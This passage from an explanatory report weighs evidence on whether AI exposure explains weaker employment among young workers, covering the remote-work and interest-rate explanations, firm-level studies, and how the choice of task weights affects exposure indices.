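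Including remote work in the regression helps if some exposed jobs can't be done from home and some remote jobs aren't exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap for young workers persists after they control for remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also found less junior hiring in exposed jobs, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that they could explain it by remote work.

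Timing is another check, because AI can't have caused a decline that started before firms used it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, argue that the decline came too early. Almost half of the fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported had happened by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release. Job postings in exposed occupations began to drop months before the release, and Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates, which rose more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Brookings reports that Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that the decline started early.

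Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. This weakens the interest-rate explanation, although the estimates cover broader occupational groups than the exposure scores do and don't separate young workers from older ones.

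They conceded part of the point about timing. When they compared workers within firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, so they think other factors explain at least some of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits the pace at which firms adopted AI better than an earlier start would. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked, which is not what we would expect from a rate shock alone.

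In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models spread. In their August 2026 revision, they acknowledge that some of the divergence predates generative AI. The divergence also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive, not estimates of AI's effect.

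Evidence from other sources is just as mixed. Stanford's SIEPR institute reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and UK. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using US data to 2024, found that employment rose more in exposed sectors. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) offers an explanation for young workers' difficulties that doesn't involve AI. Firms are making few hires and few layoffs, and people entering the workforce depend on new vacancies more than people who already have jobs do.

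Studies of individual firms can separate the effects of AI from shocks to whole occupations, since some firms adopt AI and others don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in the ADP data, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the American result could reflect other differences between adopters and non-adopters.

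A lack of correlation with pay or employment wouldn't refute an exposure score, because exposure doesn't imply adoption or job loss. A direct test would time people doing a task with and without AI. Dominski and Lee cite randomized trials in writing, coding, customer service and consulting that found productivity gains, but such trials cover only a handful of O*NET's thousands of tasks.

Forecasts are an even weaker benchmark. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the BLS projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034, and that the 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. The difference suggests that the two measures capture different things, but both tests only compare one estimate of the future with another. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) matched a version of Pew's measure to earlier BLS projections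 and found that the BLS expected some exposed occupations to grow, such as accountants and engineers, and others to decline, such as payroll clerks.

### Changing only the weights

No published study appears to have repeated an employment analysis with the same task scores but different task weights. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag, checked their results with other exposure measures. But switching measures changes the scores and often the weights, so these checks can't isolate the effect of the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the weights, which changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed, but they didn't test the new ranking against employment.

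The useful comparison is between equal or core weights and weights that vary much more, such as frequency shares or estimated time shares. Researchers have published both kinds of weights, along with the 2023 scores, and the Current Population Survey is public, so this analysis would take little work. Comparing equal weights with importance weights would reveal little, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that the two give almost identical occupation scores, which would lead to almost identical employment results.

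The choice of weights might matter more in some study designs than in others. The ADP analysis sorts about 730 occupations into five groups, so a change in weights affects the result only if it moves occupations between groups. Customer service representatives, whose young workforce has shrunk substantially, are highly exposed with either core weights or estimated time shares, so they would almost certainly stay in the top group. Actuaries, whose exposure more than doubles with time shares, might move to a higher group. Regressions like those of Dominski and Lee use each occupation's exact score, so any change in the weights could affect their results.

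If the fall in young workers' employment were about the same under every set of weights, readers could trust that finding more, but they would not learn which weights are right. A larger fall with time shares than with frequency shares would not show that time shares are more accurate, because they might simply give higher scores to occupations that remote work or interest rates had hurt. Choosing the weights that best predict job losses would also make the index useless for testing whether AI causes job losses, because the weights would have been chosen for their link to those losses.
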